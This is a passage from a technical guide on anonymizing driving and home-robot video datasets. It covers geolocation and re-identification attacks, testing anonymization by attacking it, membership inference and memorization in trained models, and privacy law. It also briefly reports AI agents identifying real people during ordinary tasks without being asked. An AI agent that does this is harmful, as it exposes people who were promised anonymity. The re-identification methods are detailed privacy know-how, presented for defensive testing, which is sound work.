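Cityscapes has been public for ten years, so the models' training data may include some of these streets, or even these frames. On 200 Mapillary images from 20 cities around the world, Gemini 3 Flash placed only 14.5% within half a kilometer of their true location. The rate for a developer's footage of ordinary suburbs is probably closer to 14.5%.

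An attacker can also combine the two methods, using a model's rough guess to narrow the area and then street matching to search it. A guess accurate to within 10 kilometers leaves 314 square kilometers to search, about 16 times the area in the San Francisco test. Street matching might work at that scale, but neither team tested the combination.

### Why removing one clue isn't enough

*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how models use other clues when one is removed. After the researchers erased a Tiffany storefront from a photograph taken in Columbus, Ohio, the model still identified the city from the other shops and the surroundings. When they instead added a plaque honoring the Cuban writer José Martí, the model placed the scene in Coral Gables, Florida.

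Their tool tries removing, replacing and adding a clue, then keeps whichever version moves a model's guess the farthest. On photographs from the collection of Luo and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 44.6% before the edits and 11.8% after, though it still named the right state for 56%. A false plaque also probably does little to stop somebody who compares the rest of the facade with images on Mapillary.

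VeilLens is more thorough. One model lists the clues, other software outlines them, an image generator paints over them, and the first model checks whether it can still infer the place. In a smaller test on 100 images, an attacker located 29% of the original images to within a kilometer of the true place, compared with 13% after one round of edits and 5% after three.

These repeated edits cause problems for driving data. Jin and colleagues found that the most heavily edited images were mainly street scenes in which the remaining clues were facades, storefronts and the road layout, which a car has to learn from. Both tools also edit images one at a time, so an attacker can search a video for the frame with the weakest edit. GeoCloak needs about 75 seconds of image generation per picture, or 12.5 hours for the 600 frames of a 20-second clip if it edits each one separately.

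### Routes from speed and turns

A car's speed can reveal its route even without video. *Elastic Pathing* (Firner, Sugrim and colleagues, 2014) responded to insurers who recorded customers' speed and described this as privacy-preserving because the data contained no locations. Insurers know where their customers live, so the paper's program started at the home address and looked for routes on a road map that fit the recorded speeds. It could rule out, for example, a route that required a right-angle turn at 80 kilometers an hour.

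The program placed the destination within 250 meters for 10% of the hundreds of trips tested and within 500 meters for 20%. It failed on most trips, but commuters repeat theirs, so an attacker gets many attempts. Gao, Firner and colleagues (2017), in *Transforming Speed Sequences into Road Rays on the Map with Elastic Pathing*, later evaluated the method on driving data from New Jersey and Seattle. More recently, the driving signals in DriveDNA predicted routes far better than chance without any coordinates.

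Training logs usually include steering or rotation as well as speed, which reveals the direction of every turn. That should narrow down routes faster than speed alone, because few places on a map fit a left turn after 240 meters followed by a right turn after another 90. Short clips are a good defense, since 20 seconds of city driving rarely contain more than one or two turns.

### What a recording shows inside a home

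A home robot or head camera records many details that the task doesn't require. HubEgo-100K's typical lens has a 114-degree diagonal field of view, so a camera pointed at a sink also records much of the kitchen.

| In the picture | What it can reveal | What a robot needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the rooms | A match with a floor plan | Nearly all of it, for moving around |
| View from a window | The street and the floor | Usually nothing |
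| Mail and parcels | Names and the address | The object, but rarely the text |
| Screens | Messages, accounts, work | Usually nothing |
| Family photographs | Faces of residents and relatives | The frame, so as not to knock it over |
| Medicines | Illnesses | The shape, and the label if it has to fetch the right one |
| Children | Their age and daily routine | How they move, so as to avoid hurting them |

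Even with the mail and the window masked, the rooms could reveal the address. Real estate websites publish photographs of interiors, often with a floor plan and the street name. An attacker could match the kitchen tiles, the fireplace and the position of the windows to listing photographs, much as a program matches a dashcam frame to Mapillary images. These features often stay the same when the furniture changes.

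For a floor plan, the attacker would use the robot's path through the rooms, or the path of a head camera, to estimate distances between walls and doors. Suppose a city has 100,000 published plans and each of five independent measurements rules out 80% of those that remain. That leaves

$$100{,}000 \times 0.2^5 = 32$$

homes, and a view from one window might decide among them. The 80% is only an illustration. In a block of identical apartments, all the measurements together might identify the building but not the apartment.

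None of the experiments described here measured how often such a search would succeed. The closest evidence is from EgoPrivacy, whose trained models often recognized where a head camera had filmed, but they compared clips with other clips rather than with property listings. A room that never appeared in a listing is much safer, unless a resident has posted pictures of it.

### How HubEgo-100K filters its recordings

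About 44% of the footage in HubEgo-100K comes from inside homes. Households account for 17% of its hours, and tradespeople working in homes account for another 27%. The dataset counts the tradespeople's hours as workplace footage, which makes up 83% of the total. Amirian and colleagues obtained the contributors' agreement, but their documentation doesn't mention whether the customers whose kitchens or bathrooms appear also agreed.

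Their software checks one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text (documents, screens, cards and number plates). It cuts every frame in which it detects a child, along with five seconds on either side. It does the same when it finds a face or private text in at least two consecutive checks. If it finds a face or private text in only one check, the developers withhold the whole segment. They also remove sound and location, and drop all recordings of care tasks performed on another person and any recordings in which faces fill much of the picture.

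Cutting is safer than blurring in one respect, because the margin also removes nearby frames in which the detector would have missed the face. But the checks are far enough apart to miss things that appear briefly. If the software checks every six seconds and a letter is readable for two, even a perfect detector has only a one-in-three chance of catching it. The description of the filter doesn't give its recall, so an outsider can't tell how many letters or faces remain.

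The list of private text also omits medicine labels, and the filter leaves rooms and the views from windows in the video. Most episodes include compass and air-pressure readings. It's hard to infer a location from one pressure reading, because pressure depends on both altitude and weather. But if a contributor recorded in the same workshop on several dates, an attacker could try to find the location by comparing the changes in pressure with local weather records. Nobody has tested this on HubEgo-100K, but few robots need air-pressure data, so deleting it would rarely make the dataset less useful.

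### What ten wearers wanted to hide

A fixed list of private things will also miss what matters to a particular household. In *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked ten people to wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses in their daily lives, then mark what they wanted to hide in their own footage.

They disagreed about ordinary objects. Three wanted shipping labels hidden, while two didn't object to showing unopened packages. Several didn't mind showing a routine computer desktop, but one wanted to hide theirs because it showed favorite cartoon characters. One wearer cared about a router only when its label showed the password. Two people marked their own legs or hands because the footage showed them shaking a leg or cracking their knuckles, which they considered bad habits. Some later marked things they had overlooked.

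The researchers trained a program on nine wearers' choices of what to hide and tested it on the tenth. It found 62% of the regions the tenth wearer had marked, but only 16% of what it masked was something that person had marked. When it could also use the tenth wearer's earlier choices, it found 84%, and 58% of what it masked was correct. These figures come from only ten people, but the improvement is large enough to be evidence against a single rule for all homes. A developer can mask a minimum set of things for everyone, such as addresses, passwords and children, and let each household add to it.

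Letting the wearer decide has limits, because a wearer can't speak for a partner or a visitor and may not notice clues to the location. In a survey by Jin and colleagues, 25 people tended to be surprised by how much the example pictures revealed about where they were taken.

The masking in EgoVeil caused a relatively small drop in models' accuracy when answering questions about the videos. One model fell from 49% to 43%, and another from 55% to 52%. But the questions were about things like where a backpack was, so the results don't show whether a robot could still learn to pick it up.

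### What each remedy costs

*Cropping* the picture to the hands and the work surface removes most windows, shelves and photographs. This suits a robot arm fixed to a bench. A robot that moves around needs to see more of the room to learn where to find a cup and how to get to it, and a car needs the edges of the picture, where pedestrians step into the road.

*Replacing the background* keeps the whole view but risks removing the variety that made the recording valuable. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's score for pouring water rose from 0.14 after training in one environment to 0.74 after training in sixteen. Much of that benefit may disappear if a developer puts the same plain kitchen in every video. Generated kitchens could restore some variety, as long as the generated counter is at the height where the real cup came to rest. In street video, the background includes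 the signs and junctions that a car must learn to read.

*Cutting segments* leaves the remaining footage accurate, but it removes the same kinds of situations every time. Only 0.1 of the 10,124 hours in HubEgo-100K show people interacting or handing things over, partly because of the filter and partly because contributors mostly recorded tasks they did alone. A robot trained on this dataset would learn almost nothing about passing someone a knife safely. A car developer who cut every segment with a face or a number plate would have hardly any city traffic left.

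*Rebuilding the scene in simulation* can remove all the original pictures. Dash2Sim reconstructed 4,244 scenes from dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities, and about half passed a check for use in a driving simulator. But the software aligns each scene with Google Street View and places it on a real map. In a test on another driving dataset, the reconstructed positions were 3 to 9 meters off, which is close enough to identify the street. To hide the place, a developer would have to move the cones, cars and pedestrians to an invented street and check that their movements still make sense there. That may work for teaching a car when to yield, but the car's vision system still has to be trained on realistic images. Simulating a household adds another problem, because software must estimate how a wet towel folds or how hard a drawer sticks.

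Covering windows, screens and paper with a plain fill is a sensible minimum for household video, because few tasks depend on them. Street video has no remedy that leaves the data as useful, so a developer who publishes it should assume that somebody can find the street.

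## Test the result by attacking it

A match rate measured on someone else's footage may not hold for a different camera, town or workforce, so developers should attack a sample of their own treated data before publishing it.

### A test in seven steps

Take the bakery's 50 camera wearers again, with blurred faces and codes instead of names. A test could go as follows:

1. *Choose the attacker*, here the manager with a named recording of every employee. Decide now what success rate would stop the release.
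2. *Assemble the outside data* this attacker could get, such as staff photos, shift times and videos that employees have posted.
3. *Separate the probe and the gallery in time*, with references from one week and probes from another, in different clothes.
4. *Run several recognizers* that rely on different features, such as the body, gait, head motion and surroundings.
5. *Retrain them on treated data*, using footage of other people that has gone through the same software.
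6. *Combine the sensors.* If gait leaves ten of the 50 bakers as candidates and starting times rule out four-fifths of those, only two remain.
7. *Report the results against chance*, next to the rate for the untreated footage. A low rate means little if the recognizer also failed on the originals.

Cheap outside data can make an attack much more successful. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to find 50 people in a British employment survey. The testers correctly matched six people using free information. After they bought commercial data for about £13 per person, they matched 12.

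The time gap can matter even more. Hanisch recorded people's facial movements with virtual-reality headsets in up to three sessions, 4 to 16 days apart. A program identified the right person 90% of the time when the training and test samples came from the same sessions, with chance at 2%. When the test samples came from a later session, the rate was 27%, with chance at 4%. For head movements, which the tasks hardly required, the rate fell from 95% to 7%. The high rates apply to an attacker with a recording from the same shift and the low rates to one with an older recording, so a developer who expects both kinds of attacker should report both rates.

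### Why a fixed recognizer flatters a defense

Suppose a program cuts every face into squares and rearranges them in the same order each time. The rearranged picture still contains all the original information, and an attacker can train a recognizer on rearranged faces. A recognizer trained on ordinary faces will probably fail, so testing with only that one could make the defense look better than it is.

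*A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to criticize how researchers evaluate anonymization. Of the 49 papers it reviews, only eight trained the recognizer on anonymized data, and only 12 used more than one recognizer.

They then tried ten treatments on pictures of 1,000 celebrities. They gave every recognizer treated reference pictures of the people it had to find. Even then, no standard recognizer identified more than 30% of the faces under nine of the treatments. The researchers then retrained one of the recognizers, ArcFace, on treated pictures of 9,000 other people, and it identified more than 60% of the blurred faces, compared with 0.1% by chance. They had chosen settings to make the treatments look strong at first, so the results are better for comparing attackers than for ranking treatments.

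Retraining doesn't always help. The recognizer trained on ordinary pictures did best against CIAGAN, a tool that replaces faces. A mixture of treated and untreated training data worked better than treated data alone against some kinds of noise. An old method called Eigenfaces was the worst on clear photographs but did better than most of the newer methods on blurred ones. A tester therefore can't tell in advance which attacker will be the most dangerous.

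In *MIRAGE*, Umair, Dev and colleagues (2026) tested their own smart-glasses system against both fixed and retrained attackers. The system puts a gray box over each person it detects before the video leaves the glasses. It also sends a cloud service a simplified skeleton with standard body proportions and slightly altered movements, which the service uses to generate a substitute person. The table shows rank-1 rates for attacks on the box and on the skeleton.

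| Attacker | Target | Untreated | Treated | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, simple pose measurements | Skeleton | 37.2% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Neural network retrained on treated poses | Skeleton | 90.3% | 26.2% | 1.9% |
| Fixed, simple comparison of outlines | Gray box | 43.7% | 17.4% | 11.1% |
| Fixed neural network | Gray box | 38.2% | 10.9% | 11.1% |

The skeleton looks nearly anonymous against the fixed attacker, but the retrained attacker still picks the right person out of 50 at almost 14 times the chance rate. Retraining doesn't account for the whole difference, because the retrained attacker also uses a much better recognizer, as its 90.3% accuracy on untreated poses shows.

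The paper's abstract describes recognition from the gray box as "essentially random guessing". That is true of the fixed neural network, but the simpler comparison of outlines did better than chance. The researchers also didn't retrain either program on gray boxes. A box around a walking person still grows and shrinks with each stride, so a recognizer trained on boxes might do better.

Umair and colleagues measured the chance score by shuffling the identity labels and running the same scoring again. It was 11%, not the 5% one might expect with 20 people, probably because some people appear in more clips than others. The network's 10.9% was therefore no better than chance, but it would have looked like a successful attack if they had assumed 5%.

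### Human testers and AI agents

A developer also needs a motivated-intruder test, in which people or AI agents try to identify someone from the data. They can use clues that recognizers miss, such as a name on a delivery slip, and look up outside information, such as a bakery's opening hours.

d'Entremont and colleagues ran a large one in October and November 2026, on search data that EU law obliges Google to share with competitors. Six testers collected the names of 98,501 people from public sources such as conference and sports programs. They built a profile of each person, and an AI model looked for searches that fitted. Google checked the suspected matches and confirmed 0.094%, or about 93 people. Each confirmed match took three hours and cost €105 on average, which the researchers consider too little to deter an attacker. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study but had no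 part in designing it or carrying out the attacks.

Someone has to check the testers' identifications, because they are often wrong. In a British test on census results, 30 staff members claimed 81 identifications, of which 40 were correct. Most of the claims (59) concerned family and friends. The ethics board for d'Entremont and colleagues' study didn't allow attacks on acquaintances, so its results leave out attackers who know their targets.

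A carmaker could solve this by running the test on people who consent. It could ask 60 volunteers to walk past its recording cars on ordinary days, then anonymize the footage as usual. With the volunteers' permission, their friends and colleagues would look for them in the result. Strangers and AI agents would get the same clips and access to the web, and the company would check every name they give against the list of volunteers. It should also count wrong names and run each agent several times. Volunteers may be easier or harder to find than other people, so the success rate applies only to them.

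A developer should also include routine jobs, such as describing a clip, in the test, because agents can identify people without being asked to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked data to real people during ordinary tasks. On the Netflix Prize data, an old collection of film ratings, agents identified 79.2% of people in the hardest setting, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching program. *AgentDoxx* (2026) recommends checking the agents' searches as well as their final answers, since either can expose a person.

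### Attacking real people's data

A successful test identifies real people, some of whom may have been promised anonymity. Bruegger (2025), in *Strategies to manage the risk of re-identification*, notes that researchers who expect to succeed are planning to process personal data, so the GDPR applies to the test itself. He recommends fixing the purpose in advance, which rules out looking up acquaintances. He also recommends using only a sample, limiting who can see the results, and stopping before the final step where possible. For example, a developer who has shown that two clips can be linked to the same baker doesn't need the baker's name.

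If the test requires names, the data holder can check them and return only totals, as Google did. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a test on online profiles whose owners already used their real names, so the right answers were known. The researchers had an AI model remove the identifying details, then tested whether agents could find the owners again. This avoids exposing anyone who chose to be anonymous, but the test may be easier or harder than a real attack, depending on what the model removes.

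Volunteers' consent to a test doesn't cover publishing the data afterward. Thees and colleagues withheld even their artificial location traces because the traces could have identified the participants.

Bruegger warns that bans on re-identification discourage responsible researchers. A publisher whose license includes such a ban, as NVIDIA's does, can exempt approved testers who report their findings privately.

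### What a small sample can't rule out

FM-Anonymize missed 10 of the 349 faces in its makers' own images, or 2.9%. The true miss rate for images from the same streets could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.2% (the 95% confidence interval). At those rates, a release with a million similar faces would leave about 14,000 to 52,000 of them exposed.

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be

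$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

A test with no failures in 300 trials can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but frames of the same pedestrian are not. The tester should therefore count each person as one trial and select both the people and the recording days at random from the whole release.

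### The people an average hides

Suppose an attacker finds the same ten of 200 people every time and each of the other 190 only 1% of the time. The average success rate is about 6%, which matches no one's actual risk and hides the ten people who have no protection.

Hanisch and colleagues suggest testing on the people who are easiest to tell apart after anonymization. In groups of 15 to 500 people, the retrained recognizer did over 10% better on faces chosen this way than on the best of ten random groups. With only 57 people in their gait data, choosing them this way did not clearly improve recognition.

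A developer can show how exposed the most identifiable people are by trying to find each person from several recordings and publishing the distribution of individual success rates. The results should include the share of people found in at least half of the attempts and the success rate for the most exposed tenth. Some people will look easy to find by chance, so the tester should pick this tenth using half of the recordings and measure the rate on the other half.

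Separate results for children, wheelchair users and other groups are also useful if the sample includes enough people from each. If it includes only 12 wheelchair users and the attacker finds none of them, the attacker's true success rate for that group could still be as high as 22%.

In the Google test, the overall rate was well below the 0.47% limit the team had set in advance, but one region exceeded it. d'Entremont and colleagues also note that an average doesn't settle the legal question, because the EDPB's draft guidelines appear to require an insignificant risk for every individual.

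### What a passed test leaves open

Bruegger compares anonymization to software security, where testers can prove that a flaw exists but not that there are none. One reason is that nobody can try every combination of clues. Umair and colleagues attacked the gray boxes and the skeletons separately, but their cloud service receives both, along with the lighting, the person's apparent gender and a record of facial expressions. An attacker who combined all of these might exceed the 26.2%.

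Outside data can also appear after the test. A baker whose kitchen was nowhere online during the test may sell the apartment a year later, and an attacker could then try to match the listing to the training data.

The recognizers and agents also improve. *AgentDoxx* tested agents on edited interview transcripts and found "a qualitative shift" between a model from April 2025 and one from July 2026. A developer should therefore keep the test set and run it again when much better models come out, although a new test comes too late for files that are already public. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* also tells organizations to review their risk assessments regularly.

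### Would a formal guarantee be better?

Thees and colleagues call for methods with formal guarantees, such as differential privacy. A proof covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, which no test can do. The usual objection is that no such guarantee exists for raw video at a useful quality.

For simple noise on pixels, the arithmetic supports the objection. DP Pix, one of the treatments that Hanisch and colleagues tested, averages a grayscale picture in squares of $b$ by $b$ pixels and adds Laplace noise to each average. The guarantee covers any change to at most $m$ pixels, and the average size of the noise is

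$$\frac{255\,m}{b^2\,\varepsilon}.$$

With their settings of $m = 16$, $b = 12$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the noise is about 14 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. But a face fills much of a 50,176-pixel picture, so a guarantee for 16 pixels doesn't hide whose face it is. Covering the whole picture at the same epsilon would take noise of more than 44,000 steps, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

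The objection is too broad. Another of the ten treatments, DP Samp, comes from a 2019 platform for analyzing video with differential privacy, and the retrained recognizer stayed below 30% against it. Hanisch and colleagues had adapted the method to color pictures, for which the proof no longer holds, so that result doesn't test the guarantee. Guarantees are also much easier to provide for results computed from video, such as the number of pedestrians per hour, than for the footage itself. A tool could use less noise if it added the noise to a short numerical description of each face, but its guarantee then wouldn't cover the person's coat, their walk or the street around them.

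Privacy claims for the newest full-body tools, including MIRAGE, still rest on attack tests rather than proofs. A developer offered a guarantee for video should ask whether epsilon covers a few pixels, one frame or everything the dataset shows of a person, because only the last would protect the woman with the crutch.

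## Check what the trained model gives away

A developer who deletes the recordings after training has no footage left to leak. But training stores what it learns in the model's parameters, and these can retain details of individual recordings. The developer may also have given the model to thousands of users. An assessor should check for three kinds of leak:

| Leak | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns |
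|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A recording and access to the model | Whether the developer trained on that recording |
| Reproduction | Access to a model that generates images or video | What a training image or clip looked like |
| Reconstruction from updates | The changes that one participant's data made to a shared model | What that participant's data looked like |

### Membership inference on robot policies

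Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output the robot's next movement. Training adjusts the model to reproduce a human operator's movements, so it tends to match the operator more closely on recordings from its training data than on new ones. To test whether a recording was used in training, an attacker can feed its images to the model and measure how far the model's movements differ from the operator's.

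Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. They fine-tuned two models, OpenVLA and π0-fast, on half of the demonstrations and held out the other half for comparison. Using a single moment of a demonstration, the attack reached an average AUROC of 0.92 on OpenVLA and 0.97 on π0-fast. At a setting that wrongly flagged only 1% of moments from the held-out half, it identified 70% of OpenVLA's training moments. Averaging over a whole demonstration raised the AUROC on OpenVLA to almost 1.

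OpenVLA also moved more smoothly on demonstrations it had trained on. Smoothness alone distinguished these from other demonstrations with an AUROC of 0.999, without any record of what the operator had done. The same attack averaged only 0.61 on π0-fast, although the paper presents the risk as general. The near-perfect scores also come from 100 training demonstrations and 100 others. Even with no false alarms among 100 demonstrations, the true false-alarm rate could be about 3%.

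All these attacks require the recording's camera images, and nearly all require the original instruction. Someone who has the recording already knows what it shows and learns only that the developer trained on it. This can still be sensitive, for example if all the training data came from patients receiving care at home. It can also help people prove that a company used their footage without permission. The researchers didn't test whether the attacks would work with a different recording of the same home, such as one a neighbor or former guest might have.

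### Copies in generated video

Some developers train *world models*, which generate driving video for training a car's software in simulation. If such a model memorizes a clip, it may show a real pedestrian to anyone who uses it.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, can reproduce pictures from their training data. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) extracted up to 698 training images from models that build a picture piece by piece. The attack gave the model part of a training image to complete and needed only 5,000 attempts. A similar attack might work on a driving model that continues a video from its opening frames, but this experiment used only still images.

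In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for copied training data in the output of general video models. They counted a generated video as a copy if at least one frame closely matched a training frame. Separately, they compared movement from frame to frame, excluding simple camera pans.

| Model | Videos with a copied frame | Videos with copied movement |
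|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD | 45.0% | 23.8% |

The researchers prompted the first four models with 500 captions from the most duplicated training videos, so ordinary prompts would probably produce fewer copies. RaMViD takes no prompts, and its 45% rate shows how much a model may copy when it learns from a small collection. Copied movement could in principle include someone's gait, but the paper's examples include a plane and a waving flag, so the rates don't measure how often a model reproduces a recognizable walk.

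There seems to be no comparable study of driving world models. Cars in a fleet repeatedly pass the same junctions and wait at the same lights, which produces near-duplicates in the training data. Before deleting the training footage, a developer can compare generated clips with it to search for copies.

Membership inference also works on video generators to some extent. In *VidLeaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a public AI model describe a video, then gave the description to the generator several times. They checked how closely the generated videos resembled the original and each other. With no other information, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.83 on AnimateDiff, 0.78 on Mira and 0.97 on InstructVideo. However, the training videos and the comparison videos came from different collections, so some of this success may reflect differences in style or subject rather than memorization.

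### What makes a model memorize

Duplicates are a major cause, because the model trains on the same picture repeatedly. Removing them helps, but Chen and colleagues caution that they aren't the only cause.

*Small fine-tuning sets* have a similar effect. Peng and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 216 demonstrations for 25,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 15,000 examples per demonstration. The attack's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the first 1,000 steps. Stopping there would have limited the leak, but the robot succeeded at 60% of its tasks then, compared with about 70% later.

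*One household recorded many times* probably combines both problems. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 similar pictures of the same kitchen, and software that removes exact duplicates would keep nearly all of them. None of these experiments varied the number of recordings per household, so a developer should test the effect directly. Limiting the footage from each home is a sensible precaution.

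More varied data may not be enough to prevent memorization. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which examines models that predict people's movements, found that memorization depends on the complexity of the data and the kind of model, not only on overfitting (fitting the training data too closely). A developer therefore can't rule out memorization just because the model does well on new data.

Masking before training limits what a model can reproduce. If a plain patch covers a person's face in every image, the model can't copy the face, but it may still copy the person's coat, their crutch and the street. It may also copy faces that the masking software missed.

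### Reconstruction from shared training updates

In federated learning, each car or robot trains on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model. These updates can reveal the data behind them. The attack works like the one on blurred number plates, except that it compares updates instead of images. If $g$ is the update the server received and $\nabla L(x)$ is the update that a guessed image $x$ would produce, the server looks for

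$$x^* = \arg\min_x d(\nabla L(x), g),$$

where $d$ measures how different the two updates are.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct training images from the updates of three object detectors, the kind of software a car uses to find pedestrians. Under normal training conditions, all the reconstructions were noise or vague color, even though each update came from a single image and the attacker knew its labels. One detector revealed faint shapes, but only in a mode that developers don't normally use for training. Of five modern image classifiers, only one allowed a partial reconstruction.

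These results are reassuring about a server that has no other help. The researchers left out attackers who use an image generator trained on similar pictures, and they warn that their conclusions don't cover them. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, but they published details of an attack stronger than earlier ones of its kind.

Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker that help in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, a study of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters and so reveals less in each update. In their attack, the server chooses the model's design and adds parameters that record where each part of the picture belongs. On small portraits, these position parameters cut the reconstruction's squared error to about a sixth of its level without them. The pictures were at most 128 pixels wide, and most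 tests used one picture per update.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned their robot policies with the same low-rank method, so robot developers shouldn't assume it protects their data. But neither reconstruction study tested robot policies. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that image attacks don't carry over directly to control data, because the reconstructed states and actions may be physically impossible. The participants should check who chooses the model's design and how many images go into each update.

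### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a result, can also apply to training. The usual method repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute each one's gradient, the change in the parameters that would reduce the error on that example.
2. Clip any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$ to that length, so that no example can have more than a set influence.
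3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise and update the model with the average.
4. Count how much of the privacy budget, epsilon, the step has used, and stop when the budget runs out.

For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the update is based on

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \sigma C z\right),$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength.

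As with location data, the guarantee depends on what epsilon covers. If a household contributed 100 clips, an epsilon of 1 per clip allows an epsilon of up to 100 for the household, which is no meaningful protection. The developer should instead combine each household's clips into one gradient and limit the size of that gradient.

Private training works best with many contributors. If every contributor takes part in every step, the noise in the average is proportional to $\sigma C/B$. For the same guarantee, the noise would be about 61 times smaller with the 12,227 contributors to HubEgo-100K than with 200. Private training therefore harms a model most when the fine-tuning set is small, which is also when memorization is a particular concern. Clipping also limits what a model can learn from rare examples, such as a pedestrian with a crutch.

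In image recognition, private training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but less if the developer starts from a model already trained on public pictures. The guarantee then doesn't cover the people in those pictures. How much private training would affect a robot policy's performance remains an open question. Peng and colleagues tested five defenses, but not private training. Switching off random parts of the network while the robot was working gave the best trade-off, reducing the attack's AUROC from about 0.92 to 0.72 with 67% task success. Adding noise to the movements or rounding them also reduced the leak, but made the robot fail much more often. A developer considering private training should train the same policy with and without it, then compare task success and attack success.

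### When a model counts as anonymous

In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), Europe's regulators consider a model anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract personal data from the model itself, and that someone could obtain it by using the model, even by accident. Containing parameters instead of records does not by itself make a model anonymous. As with datasets, the assessor has to consider all reasonably likely means.

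The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough evaluation. A model that anyone can download has to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use. Developers should document their tests, which may include membership inference and reconstruction. Passing a test is evidence that the model resists that attack, but not others. The EDPB also lists differential privacy among the measures regulators should look for.

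Peng and colleagues' result would count against a claim that a robot policy is anonymous, but the assessor would still have to ask who could realistically obtain a matching recording and whether that recording would identify anyone.

The EDPB has since published two relevant drafts. Under its anonymization guidelines, the same data can be anonymous for one holder but not another, so a model's status could also depend on who has it. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern developers who collect training data online, which could include dashcam video. The guidelines suggest filtering the data and, where feasible, anonymizing or replacing them with synthetic data.

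Anonymity also matters if a developer trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may make later use of the model unlawful too, and another company that deploys it should check how the developer obtained the data. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation unless operating it involves other personal data.

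### Deletion requests after training

Suppose the woman with the crutch asks the carmaker to delete her data after the company has used it to train a model. The company can delete her clips if it can find them. If the model is anonymous, it contains no personal data to delete. Otherwise, her request may also cover the model.

*Retraining without her clips* is the most reliable answer. This may be practical for a fine-tuned robot policy, since Peng and colleagues needed only 17 to 28 hours on four data-center graphics cards for each version of OpenVLA. Retraining the large model underneath takes far more computation. A developer can reduce the work by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate model on each, so that a request requires retraining only one. But each model then learns from less varied data, and a car would have to run all 20 and combine their outputs.

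*Machine unlearning* usually means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. For example, a developer can train the model to do worse on one person's clips while keeping its performance on the rest. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the common methods don't prove that those clips no longer affect the model.

Membership inference is a partial check. After unlearning, the attack should do no better than chance at telling her clips from similar ones that the developer never used. An AUROC far below 0.5 is also a failure, because a model that does unusually badly on her clips would reveal that she had been in the training data. Even if this attack scores 0.5, a different one could still succeed.

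Retraining, unlearning and this check all require at least some of the recordings. A developer who deleted them all after training may be unable to find her clips or remove their influence. Keeping the recordings makes deletion requests easier to fulfill but leaves more footage that could leak. As a compromise, a developer could keep them on a closed server until the next scheduled training run and exclude from that run everyone who has asked for deletion by then. This wouldn't change copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

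## Choose safeguards for data that stay identifiable

If the attacks succeed, or fail only on a version of the data that is useless, the developer should treat the recordings as personal data. It can still use them, but it has to limit what it collects, who has access and what those people may do with the recordings. These safeguards reduce how many people could identify somebody and how much they could learn, but they don't make the recordings anonymous.

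### Record and upload less

*Collecting less* is the most reliable safeguard, because footage that was never recorded can't leak. If a developer needs only some of the information in a picture, *filtering on the device* can remove the rest before anyone sees it. SHRP2, a US study that filmed more than 3,000 volunteer drivers between 2010 and 2013, did this for passengers. The drivers had agreed to continuous video of their faces, but their passengers hadn't. To count the passengers, the equipment took occasional still pictures of the cabin and blurred them permanently.

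The best masking software is still too slow to run in a car. FM-Anonymize would need about 630 graphics cards to keep up with seven cameras at 30 frames a second. A carmaker can use a faster, less accurate detector in the car and a better one on its servers, but any faces the car's detector misses will stay exposed until the server's detector runs.

Filtering is also permanent, so a developer who later wants to know whether pedestrians looked at the car can't find out from filled-in faces. Keeping a small random sample of originals under strict access rules would preserve some of this information without storing everyone's face.

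*Uploading only selected events* leaves most of a recording in the vehicle until new footage overwrites it. Nexar's cameras, for example, automatically upload critical incidents. If a car drives for an hour a day and uploads two 20-second clips, the company receives about 1% of the footage and no continuous record of the trip. SHRP2 similarly recorded sound for only 30 seconds after a driver pressed a button to report an incident.

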